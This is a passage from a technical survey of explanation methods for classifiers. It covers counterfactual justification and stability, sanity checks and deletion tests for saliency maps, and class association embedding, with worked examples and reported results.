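A classifier can also assign a class to a region that contains no training examples of that class. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained a small random forest, a model that combines several decision trees, on two crescent-shaped groups of points. The forest classified 98% of the test points correctly, but it assigned one class to a small square region inside the other class's area, where the first class had no training points.

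They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. To look for unjustified ones, they sampled many points around each test input, out to the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. They then linked neighbouring points with the same predicted class into chains and widened the area to see which chains reached a training example.

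Between 29% and 81% of test inputs had an unconnected region nearby, depending on the dataset and classifier. The highest figure was for data on criminal reoffending, where on average 27% of the sampled points in the other class were unjustified. Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual methods on the inputs where more than 25% of these points were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals were justified, but on a small dataset of iris flowers the share fell to 63%. At least on the larger dataset, then, the methods pick points in unconnected regions less often than one would expect from how common those regions are.

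A counterfactual in a pocket is faithful to the model, since the class does change there. But no known case supports it, so a doctor would have little reason to act on it, and the pocket may disappear when somebody retrains the model. Connection to the training data doesn't rule out adversarial examples, since Laugel and colleagues report early experiments in which adversarial examples met their definition of connection.

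### Similar people, different advice

*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) argues that a counterfactual should also be stable. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$ satisfy $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \ge 4$, so the boundary is an arc. For an applicant at $(0.1, 0)$, the nearest boundary point is $(2, 0)$. For another at $(0, 0.1)$, it is $(0, 2)$. The applicants are only 0.14 apart, but one is told to earn more and the other to save more.

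Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, consider such differences unfair to individuals. They proved that if two inputs are at most $\epsilon$ apart, their nearest counterfactuals are at most

$$2\epsilon + 2D$$

apart, where $D$ is the distance from the first input to its counterfactual. Advice can therefore vary most for people far from the boundary, who already have the most to change.

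They also report that instability grows with the number of features, even for linear classifiers. If we add independent noise with variance 1 to each of $d$ features, the average squared distance between the old and new counterfactuals is $d - 1$. But the average squared distance between the old and new inputs is $d$, so the counterfactuals are closer together than the inputs. The advice in a linear model also always points in the same direction and changes only in size, so the arc is a better example of unfair advice.

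Their remedy is to accept only counterfactuals that are reasonably common in the target class. On a wine dataset, this cut the typical distance between the counterfactual for an input and the counterfactual for a noisy copy of it from about 10 to about 2. On breast cancer data and handwritten digits, the reduction was only 4% to 14%. Some of this stability may come from sending everyone towards the same typical cases, which would make the advice more consistent but less personal.

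### Keeping the search near real data

Several other methods restrict the search to realistic inputs. Most use a generator, a model trained to produce new examples like those in a dataset.

| Approach | How it restricts the search | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Density threshold | Rejects inputs that are too rare in the target class | The estimate of what is rare is accurate |
| Autoencoder | Changes a short code for the input, then decodes it | The decoder can produce every relevant change, and similar codes mean similar inputs |
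| Flow (invertible network) | Changes a code that corresponds to exactly one input | Small changes to the code are small in a meaningful sense |
| Diffusion model | Adds noise to the image and removes it with a trained network | The network learned from images like the one being explained |

Diffusion models are now a major approach to generating counterfactuals for images. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME uses the classifier's gradient to guide denoising, while ACE starts from an adversarial change and uses the diffusion model to make it more meaningful. Other methods need text descriptions or extra supervision as well as the classifier.

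A realistic counterfactual can still be an adversarial example. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that a counterfactual method based on an autoencoder and a method for making "natural" adversarial examples have the same objective when they share a generator. A generator trained on images without watermarks may also be unable to add or remove one, so its counterfactuals can miss a classifier's reliance on watermarks. Class association embedding, the remedy that Xie and colleagues propose for local traps, also depends on an opaque generator.

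### Smoothing the classifier

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that keeping the search near real images doesn't stop it from following small, accidental variations in the classifier's score. Their method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), therefore smooths the classifier too.

The savings model shows why this can work. If we average the score over all savings within £4,000 on either side, and count an overdraft as zero savings, the average keeps rising from £500 to £5,000. With a large enough $\lambda$, both trapped applicants would escape. Averaging over only £1,000 on either side gets the first applicant off the plateau, but both then stop at about £2,330.

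Averaging an image classifier directly would take too much computation, so SCE trains a second network to imitate it. This surrogate uses smoother activation functions and learns from blended and adversarially altered images, which makes its gradient less erratic. The search follows the surrogate's gradient through a diffusion model. After each step, it restores parts of the original image so that few regions change. It stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes. To find a second counterfactual, SCE blocks the changes it made for the first.

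Bender and colleagues compared SCE with three other diffusion methods. The first number in each cell is the percentage of images whose class changed. The second is the percentage of those changes that also worked on another network trained to imitate the classifier, which tests for adversarial examples.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99 / 98 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 81 / 93 |
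| Blond hair | 51 / 80 | 92 / 64 | 75 / 52 | 91 / 98 |
| Smiling, with a misleading copyright tag | 34 / 56 | 89 / 12 | 58 / 15 | 94 / 100 |
| Artificial images of squares | 3 / 100 | 32 / 28 | 24 / 37 | 100 / 96 |
| Tissue samples | 57 / 29 | 93 / 45 | 78 / 60 | 53 / 100 |

SCE did best overall, but ACE did better on the ordinary smiling task, and SCE failed to change the class of almost half the tissue samples. Even that failure rate may make SCE look better than it is, because SCE searches on one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another.

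When Bender and colleagues removed the smoothing, SCE's success rate on the squares fell from 100% to 2%. DiME reached 32% without smoothing, so smoothing is essential to SCE but not to every search. Removing only the diffusion model from SCE cut its success rate to 48.5%, and only 41% of those changes passed the test for adversarial examples. A follow-up, *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026), tried SmoothGrad and another smoothing method in place of the surrogate's gradient. Both did better than the plain gradient but worse than the surrogate.

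Better evidence for SCE comes from a test of whether its counterfactuals help repair a faulty classifier. A simulated user who knew the right answers used the counterfactuals to propose corrections to the training data, and Bender and colleagues retrained the classifier. With SCE, errors fell by 93% on the squares, 70% on the tagged faces and 22% on the tissue samples. The best reductions from the other methods were 9%, 38% and 16%. An engineer would have to recognise the faults without being given the answers, so the gains in practice may be smaller.

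## How to test whether an explanation is wrong

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network's prediction, so we can't test an explanation by comparing it with the correct one. Artificial tasks such as XAI-TRIS, the input shift of Kindermans and colleagues, and the precise yes-or-no questions of Bilodeau and colleagues do supply a known answer. For real networks and real images, researchers mostly check whether an explanation has some property that a correct one should have. A good explanation can fail such a check, and a bad one can pass, if something other than that property also affects the result.

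### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a network should change when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps stay the same in these tests, they can't help anyone find faults in what the network has learned.

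Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when all the model's weights were random, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. A person judging by eye would probably still prefer them to the noisier gradient maps, because crisp outlines of a bird look convincing.

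The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. Suppose an image has three black pixels and two white ones, with values $(0,0,0,1,1)$. Gradient times input gives $(0,0,0,2,-1)$ with the trained network and $(0,0,0,-1,2)$ with the scrambled one. The correlation between these maps is −0.88, but it is +0.69 if we drop the signs, because the black pixels score zero with any network. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in a large image network. The rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers, while the unsigned maps still showed the bird in the image. Someone who looks only at unsigned maps may therefore be unable to tell a trained network from a random one, even if the signed scores pass the test.

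### Why a map may change too much or too little

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a common way of comparing maps rewards noise. The structural similarity index compares two images patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.5 score about 0.50, while two maps of unrelated noise score about 0.005. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get the best result. Noise also helps the plain gradient in this test, because the gradient is noisy in deep networks.

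Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same after weights are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, it can't affect the output, even when the layers above them are scrambled. Large activations also tend to stay influential. By their formula, if one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size, the smaller activations contribute more under random weights at most about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer, scrambling that layer may hardly alter the output, and then a faithful explanation should hardly change either. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one such layer in ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated.

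They recommend using the test only to decide whether scrambling changes an explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This defence is weaker for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when no trained layers were left. Yet Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient when Binder and colleagues blurred each method's highest-ranked regions and measured how far the prediction fell.

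Whether a method passes a sanity check can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks Guided Backpropagation passed, because its maps for a trained network highlighted the relevant object and looked different from its maps for a random network.

Later versions of the test try to correct the comparison. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that reduces noise by sampling and another that avoids similarity measures. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) drops the structural similarity index and reports two other measures. The table shows its results for VGG-16, comparing maps from the trained network with maps from a fully scrambled copy. A value near 0 means the maps changed.

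| Method | Rank correlation, ignoring signs | Similarity of edge directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.08 | 0.87 |

Kernel SHAP does as well as SmoothGrad on the first measure and worst on the second. LIME and Kernel SHAP score patches whose outlines come from the image, so their maps keep the same edges even when the scores inside the patches change completely. The edge measure is therefore a poor test of whether their scores depend on the network.

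Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, can stay high even when the ranking changes completely. The lists $(1.0, 1.1)$ and $(1.1, 1.0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but rank the two features in opposite orders. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps built into an image classifier kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after scrambling, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Current studies also tend to treat passing the test as a minimum requirement. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, describes the test as necessary for trustworthy attribution but not enough to establish scientific validity.

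### Removing the features with the highest scores

A deletion test changes the input instead of the network. It removes features in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and measures how fast the output falls. If the explanation has found the features that matter, the output should fall quickly. The area over the perturbation curve summarises this as

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr],$$

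where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals and $L$ is the total number of removals. Researchers average this over many inputs, and a larger area is better. Many studies report the area under the curve instead, in which case smaller is better.

The earlier model adds 0.2 to its score if patch A is present and 0.7 if at least one of patches B and C is present. For this model, LIME ranked A first with a narrow kernel but ranked B and C above A with a wide one.

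| Patches removed | Score, order A, B, C | AOPC so far | Score, order B, C, A | AOPC so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.40 |

The order A, B, C scores better if the deletion test stops after one removal, but B, C, A scores better if it continues. The test therefore can't determine which ranking is right until someone chooses how many features to remove, and both rankings describe the model correctly in different ways.

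The more common objection is that removing pixels produces images unlike those the model was trained on, which may itself lower the output. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect could be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

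### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each explanation method, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained new networks on the modified training images, and measured their accuracy on the modified test images. Lower accuracy means the method is better at finding informative pixels.

They checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked useful. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones started to go.

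On three large sets of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map. The only methods that clearly beat the random ranking either square the noisy gradient maps before averaging them or take their variance. But these results depend on what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. Suppose a network recognises a cat by its left ear alone. A correct explanation marks the left ear, but a network retrained without that ear can use the right one, so its accuracy may not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that was explained, and that redundant features can prevent a drop in accuracy.

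The shape of the removed area can also be a clue to what the image showed. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole is bird-shaped, and a new network can learn to recognise that shape. In 2022, Rong and colleagues showed that such clues strongly affected the results of retraining tests. Their fix, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a slightly noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the hole harder to see. ROAD also skips the retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%, but its result again depends on how the original network reacts to the filled-in pixels.

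Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem with both tests. They blurred attribution maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring can't add information about the network to a map, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Part of the reason is that neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so removing a solid block destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy on bird photographs when a random half of the pixels was removed one by one, but only 28% when half was removed as a single random rectangle, although neither choice used the model.

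Blurring could still make a map more accurate. If a gradient map consists of a correct pattern plus random noise, averaging neighbouring pixels may bring it closer to the pattern, even though it discards information. So some improvements may have been real, but Song and colleagues' results show that a sharp map and a blurry one can score differently in these tests simply because of their texture. A fair comparison would first blur all the maps equally.

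Random maps can also do surprisingly well in deletion tests without retraining. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports a deletion test on VGG-16, where lower scores are better, in which a random map scored 3.57. Six standard methods, including integrated gradients and occlusion, scored between 4.45 and 6.03, and four of the six versions of the paper's own methods also scored worse than the random map. Deletion results are hard to interpret without a random map for comparison. Here, the comparison suggests that the test mostly measured something other than whether a map had found the important regions.

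### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much these choices matter in medicine. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, then ran deletion tests on 116 scans, removing patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a constant: a black far darker than anything in the test scans, an equally extreme white, or the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the transformer from using the patch.

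The table gives the area under the curve for three of the explanation methods, and lower values are better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations position by position, without averaging the gradients first.

| How the patch is removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
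|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM is only 0.008 better than a random removal order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead grows to 0.176. The black patches disrupted the network so much that the order of removal hardly mattered, so a researcher who tried only black patches might wrongly conclude that all the maps were useless.

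Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods also changes. Grad-CAM ranks above Gradient Attention Rollout with white patches but slightly below it with black ones. It also does better in an insertion test, which restores patches to an empty image, but worse if the deletion test stops after 30% of the patches. These differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the order of the two best methods could be due to chance. The fact that almost all of the difference from random disappears is much stronger evidence that the type of removal matters.

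The comparison also depends on whether each method uses information about the class being explained. Grad-CAM explains the score of a particular class, while some attention maps are the same for every class. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's result worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. But they also changed how the averaged maps treat negative gradients, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the loss of class information.

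They prefer attention masking because it removes a patch without adding an artificial colour. Their evidence comes from one network with 57% accuracy. A map can faithfully describe a poor classifier, but the ranking of methods may not hold for a better one.

### Regions that cannot affect the output

We know part of the correct explanation if a network is designed so that some inputs can't affect a given output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao and colleagues arranged several photographs of different classes in a grid and connected each class output to only one cell. Any attribution of that output to the other cells was therefore certainly wrong.

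Grad-CAM can fail this test because it averages gradients over the whole grid. Suppose the network detects fur with a strength of 4 in two cells, but only the left cell is connected to the output. The gradient is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the average is ½, and Grad-CAM gives both cells a score of ½ × 4 = 2. HiResCAM multiplies each cell's strength by its own gradient and correctly gives $(4, 0)$. But HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in the deletion tests on breast scans, so giving no score to regions that cannot affect the output does not guarantee a good ranking of the regions that can.

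The plain gradient passes this test automatically because the slope for an unconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also passes automatically because covering an unconnected cell changes nothing. Passing therefore doesn't show how well a method divides the credit within the connected cell. The test also uses an altered network and unusual images. But when a method fails, the failure can't be explained by the network using the wrong part of the image.

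Rao and colleagues also point out that researchers often apply different methods at different layers, for example Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and the gradient at the input. A difference in results may therefore come from the layer rather than the method, so they compared all the methods at the same layers.

### Comparing maps with experts' markings

In medicine, an obvious check is whether a saliency map marks the same region as a doctor. In 2021, Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays where experts had marked a collapsed lung or pneumonia. They measured the match by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the map ranks every marked pixel above all others. For collapsed lungs, the maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to outline the condition scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the maps scored between 0.160 and 0.519,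 while a network trained to draw boxes around the condition scored 0.596.

In *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists who had marked ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which is unsurprising because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

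These results are good evidence against using saliency maps to show a doctor where the disease is, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the networks. The networks that Arun and colleagues used for comparison were trained on examples with the disease marked, whereas a classifier is trained only on whether the disease is present and may rely on something else. If it relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a correct map marks the corner and gets a poor score. A method that always highlighted the lungs would get a fairly good score without any access to the network.

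An experiment on the classifier can help separate these cases, as masking did for the retinal scan. If hiding the radiologist's region leaves the prediction unchanged while hiding the corner reverses it, the classifier is at fault. Arun and colleagues also ran the randomisation test on their eight methods. Five failed it on the collapsed-lung data and two on the pneumonia data, so at least some of the maps had problems that did not come from the classifier.

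*Playing the Network Backward* makes a similar comparison with the outlines of objects in photographs. Its own method put 71% of the total score inside the object, compared with 64% for a transformer version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn. Layer-wise relevance propagation did better in a deletion test. The paper notes that a sharper map can leave out evidence from outside the object that the network uses.

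Results also depend on how a match is scored. In a "pointing game", which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, Kernel SHAP had the best score, with 96% of images correct. But Kernel SHAP gives every pixel in a patch the same score, and the test counted a success if any pixel in the top patch lay on the object. When the test instead used a single pixel drawn from the top patch, Kernel SHAP no longer had the best score.

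### Agreement between methods

When no test is decisive, running several methods and trusting whatever they agree on may not help, because the methods can disagree. In the comparison of six methods that Sarpong and Commey cite, Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5. They called this "the disagreement problem" and found that practitioners resolve such conflicts with improvised rules of thumb.

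A low rank correlation can exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose two methods rank ten features. They agree on the first two but put the other eight in opposite orders. The rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 168}{10 \times 99} \approx -0.02,$$

where 168 is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If the last eight features hardly affect the prediction, a user who reads only the top two would see no disagreement at all. Comparing the top few features avoids this problem, but someone then has to choose how many to compare.

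Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because the methods can share a fault. In the earlier saturation example, the gradient and occlusion both gave each feature a score of zero, although the output depended on those features. Disagreement is still useful because it shows that the choice of method affects the conclusion, and the user should then test the disputed features on the model.

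### Whether people find the fault

Since debugging is one of the main reasons for explaining a prediction, researchers can also give people a faulty model and see whether the explanations help them notice. Adebayo and colleagues did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). Participants mostly failed to identify defective models from the attribution maps and relied on the models' predictions instead.

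A 2022 follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined faults the user doesn't know about in advance. Adebayo and three colleagues added artificial clues to training images so they could verify which networks relied on them. The explanation methods were ineffective when the user didn't know what clue to look for, especially if the clue was hard to see on a map, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a clue the network did not rely on.

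This makes the successes with watermarks less reassuring. A watermark is a small, visible object, and anyone who sees it highlighted can guess what is wrong. If a network relies on blur, a correct map may highlight the whole background, which gives the reader no reason to think of blur. An explanation can therefore be faithful without helping the reader find the fault. A wrong map may also help someone find the fault, for example if it happens to highlight a watermark because watermarks stand out.

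Studies of this kind come closest to what users need, but their results depend on the participants, the time they have and what else they can see. Asking people how much they trust a map cannot replace them, because the students in the study by Bhusal and colleagues trusted a network most when it was less accurate than the ordinary network.

### What each test can and cannot show

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
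|---|---|---|
| Scrambling weights or labels | A map that never changes does not depend on what the network learned | That a map which changes is right, or that the map which changes most is best |
| Deletion without retraining | Removing the marked features changes this network's output more than removing random ones | Whether the output fell because of lost information or because the input looks strange |
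| Deletion with retraining | The marked features contain information that a new network cannot replace | Whether the original network used those features |
| Image grids | Attribution to an unconnected region is certainly wrong | Whether a method divides the credit correctly within the connected region |
| Experts' markings | Whether a map locates what an expert considers relevant | Whether a mismatch is the fault of the map or of the network |
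| Agreement between methods | Whether the conclusion depends on the choice of method | Which method is right, or whether they share a fault |
| Finding planted faults | Whether people can use the explanations for a particular task | Whether the explanations are faithful, or would help with other faults |

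## Explaining one image with a model of the whole dataset

Xie and colleagues propose class association embedding as a remedy for local traps. The method trains a generator on the whole dataset, rather than on one image, to learn which features distinguish the classes. To explain an image, it changes only those features until the predicted class changes.

### Separating the class from the individual

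An encoder turns each image into two codes. The class code has eight numbers and should contain whatever distinguishes the classes, such as a lesion. The individual code should contain everything else, such as the shape of a particular patient's retina. A decoder turns any pair of codes back into an image.

Training uses random pairs of images from different classes. Suppose scan $A$ shows a disease and scan $B$ is healthy. Their class codes are $c_A$ and $c_B$, and their individual codes are $s_A$ and $s_B$. The program swaps the class codes, and the decoder $G$ produces two new images:

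$$x'_A = G(c_B, s_A), \qquad x'_B = G(c_A, s_B).$$

The first should look like patient A without the disease, and the second like patient B with it. The program then encodes the new images and swaps the class codes back, which should restore the original scans. The method therefore needs no scans of the same patient before and after falling ill. A third network, the discriminator, judges whether an image looks real and which class it belongs to. The encoder and decoder learn by minimising a weighted sum of penalties:

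| Penalty | When it applies | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Decoding an image's own two codes doesn't reproduce the image | 10 |
| Class code | Encoding a new image doesn't return the class code that went into it | 1 |
| Individual code | Encoding a new image doesn't return the individual code that went into it | 1 |
| Cycle | Swapping the class codes back doesn't restore the original image | 10 |
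| Realism | The discriminator recognises a new image as artificial | 1 |
| Classification | The discriminator assigns a new image to the wrong class | 1 |

Suppose part of the lesion remains in the individual code $s_A$. When the decoder combines this code with a healthy class code, the new image still shows part of the lesion, and the discriminator marks it as artificial or diseased. Over many pairs, these penalties push the lesion out of the individual code. The decoder still needs the lesion information to reproduce scan $A$, so that information has to move into the class code, which has only eight numbers and can hold little that is irrelevant.

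The individual code has no such limit. It contains 256 × 64 × 64 numbers, more than a million, while a colour image of the size used here has fewer than 200,000. It could store the entire image, including the lesion, so only the penalties keep class information out of it.

### From codes to a saliency map

To explain an image, the program draws a straight line from the image's class code to the class code of an image from another class. It combines points along this line with the original individual code and decodes them, producing a series of images that gradually change class. The program can stop when the classifier's prediction changes. The saliency map adds up the differences between successive images, giving more weight to steps where the classifier's probability changed more. Xie and colleagues also use a shortcut, subtracting the original image from the last one.

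This can avoid the local trap in the earlier two-feature example, where the gradient ranked $a$ above $b$ although $a$ alone could never change the class. Suppose that in the dataset $a$ varies equally in both classes, while $b$ is near 0 in one class and near 1.6 in the other. The class code would then store $b$, and the individual code would store $a$. Moving the class code would raise $b$ from 0 to 1.6, which is far enough to change the class. The direction doesn't depend on the slope at the input, so it doesn't matter that the score rises at first.

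However, this route misses the nearest class change by straight-line distance, at $(0.5, 1.32)$, because it does not change $a$. The method avoids the trap by following the typical difference between the classes, which is not always the smallest change that alters the prediction.

### The experiments

Xie and colleagues used retinal scans, chest X-rays, photographs of faces and two sets of brain scans. They trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset and compared their method with nine others, including LIME, Grad-CAM and three methods that use generators (StylEx, LAGAN and ICAM-reg). The table gives the area over the perturbation curve from a deletion test (higher is better). The last two columns give the percentage of test images whose predicted class changed as intended after a code swap.

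| Dataset | Class association embedding | Best rival | LIME | Successful swaps | Successful swaps, ICAM-reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.571 | 0.513 (LIME) | 0.513 | 92.3% | 60.0% |
| Brain scans, first set | 0.116 | 0.105 (LAGAN) | 0.046 | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Brain scans, second set | 0.605 | 0.584 (StylEx) | 0.387 | 91.8% | 15.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.917 | 0.912 (LAGAN) | 0.695 | 91.8% | 38.0% |
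| Faces | 0.293 | 0.274 (LAGAN) | 0.261 | 98.5% | 82.2% |

The code swaps are the stronger result. They show that the eight numbers contain most of the information the classifier needs to assign a class, even for images outside the generator's training set. A separate classifier that received only the class codes identified 95.6% of the retinal scans correctly, compared with 59.6% for the corresponding code in ICAM-reg. After training, which took between 2.6 and 18.7 hours per dataset, the method produced each map in 25 milliseconds, compared with 19 seconds for LIME.

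The deletion results are much closer. The lead on chest X-rays is only 0.005, and Xie and colleagues give no error bars. But the method came first on all five datasets with the same settings. If all ten methods were equally good and the results independent, a given method would do this by chance once in 100,000 times. Chance could therefore explain the chest X-ray result, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

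A bias in the test is harder to rule out. The test covers each high-scoring pixel with a 7 × 7 patch of random values, which is unlike anything in the training data. It may also favour finely detailed maps. Ten adjacent pixels in a row produce overlapping patches that cover 112 pixels, while ten scattered pixels can cover 490. Unless the program corrects for overlap, the test destroys more of the image for a map with scattered peaks than for a smooth one. The test uses the same random patches for every method, which reasonably answers the concern about unfamiliar patches but does not remove the possible advantage for detailed maps.

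The results also give little support to Xie and colleagues' argument that every rival did poorly on at least two datasets because deceptive local patterns trapped it. LAGAN, which masks regions instead of moving through a shared class code, was the best or second-best rival on all five datasets.

### Is the straight line a good route?

A straight line in code space has no special meaning for the classifier. Suppose the line runs from the class code $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so its midpoint is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Another generator could store the cube of the second number in place of the number itself and produce exactly the same images. The straight line in its code space has the same endpoints, but the midpoint corresponds to $(0.5, 0.79)$ in the first code. The two generators would therefore produce different images along the line, and the classifier's prediction might change at a different place.

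Xie and colleagues can reply that their code space is smooth. When they blended class codes from the same class, 93% to 98% of the resulting images were classified as intended. They also showed a path between two classes along which the classifier's probability changes steadily. These results are good evidence that the space has few holes, but they don't show that the straight line is the shortest route.

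*A Weakly Supervised and Globally Explainable Learning Framework for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on brain tumours, replaces the straight line with a route through clusters of class codes. The clusters overlap, and any two that share an image are linked. A standard route-finding algorithm searches for the shortest chain of links from the image's own cluster to a randomly chosen cluster of healthy scans. The decoder generates an image from the average class code of each cluster along the chain, and the program stops when the prediction changes. The difference between that last image and the original should outline the tumour.

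They compared these outlines with experts' outlines by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | BraTS2020 | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's class code, without a route | 0.405 | 0.516 |
| Straight line | 0.452 | 0.537 |
| Shortest chain of clusters | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| TS-CAM, the best rival | 0.581 | 0.550 |

The first two rows are the procedures from the original method, and both did worse than TS-CAM, a method based on a transformer's attention. So the route matters, and the original choice was poor for this task. But the chain of clusters differs from the straight line in more than its route, because it also uses average codes. An average code may be more typical of healthy scans and decode into a cleaner image, so part of the gain may not come from the route. The comparison also measures how well the method finds tumours,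 which may not be what the classifier relied on.

### The data or the classifier

Suppose all the diseased scans in a dataset come from one hospital, which prints a small mark in the corner, and the classifier uses only the lesion. The mark distinguishes the classes, so the generator would probably store it in the class code. The explanation would then show both the mark and the lesion changing, although the mark had no effect on the prediction. Weighting each step by the change in probability wouldn't help if both features changed at the same steps.

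The shortcut can make the problem worse. If the discriminator learns the true labels and the map is the difference between the first image and a fully swapped one, the classifier isn't used to produce the map. Scrambling the classifier's weights would then leave the map unchanged, which is the failure the randomisation test is meant to detect.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the classifier itself can judge the class instead of the discriminator. In their 2023 preprint, they checked swapped retinal scans with a separate ResNet-50, which assigned the intended class to 92.6% of the scans changed from healthy to diseased and 93.7% of those changed the other way. This is close to the best one could expect, because the ResNet-50 classified only 94.5% of real scans correctly. As another remedy, they propose training the generator further on the images where the ResNet-50's class differs from the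 intended one. Both remedies make it more likely that the new image changes the prediction, but neither removes the printed mark, because an image with both the mark and the lesion changed still gets the intended class.

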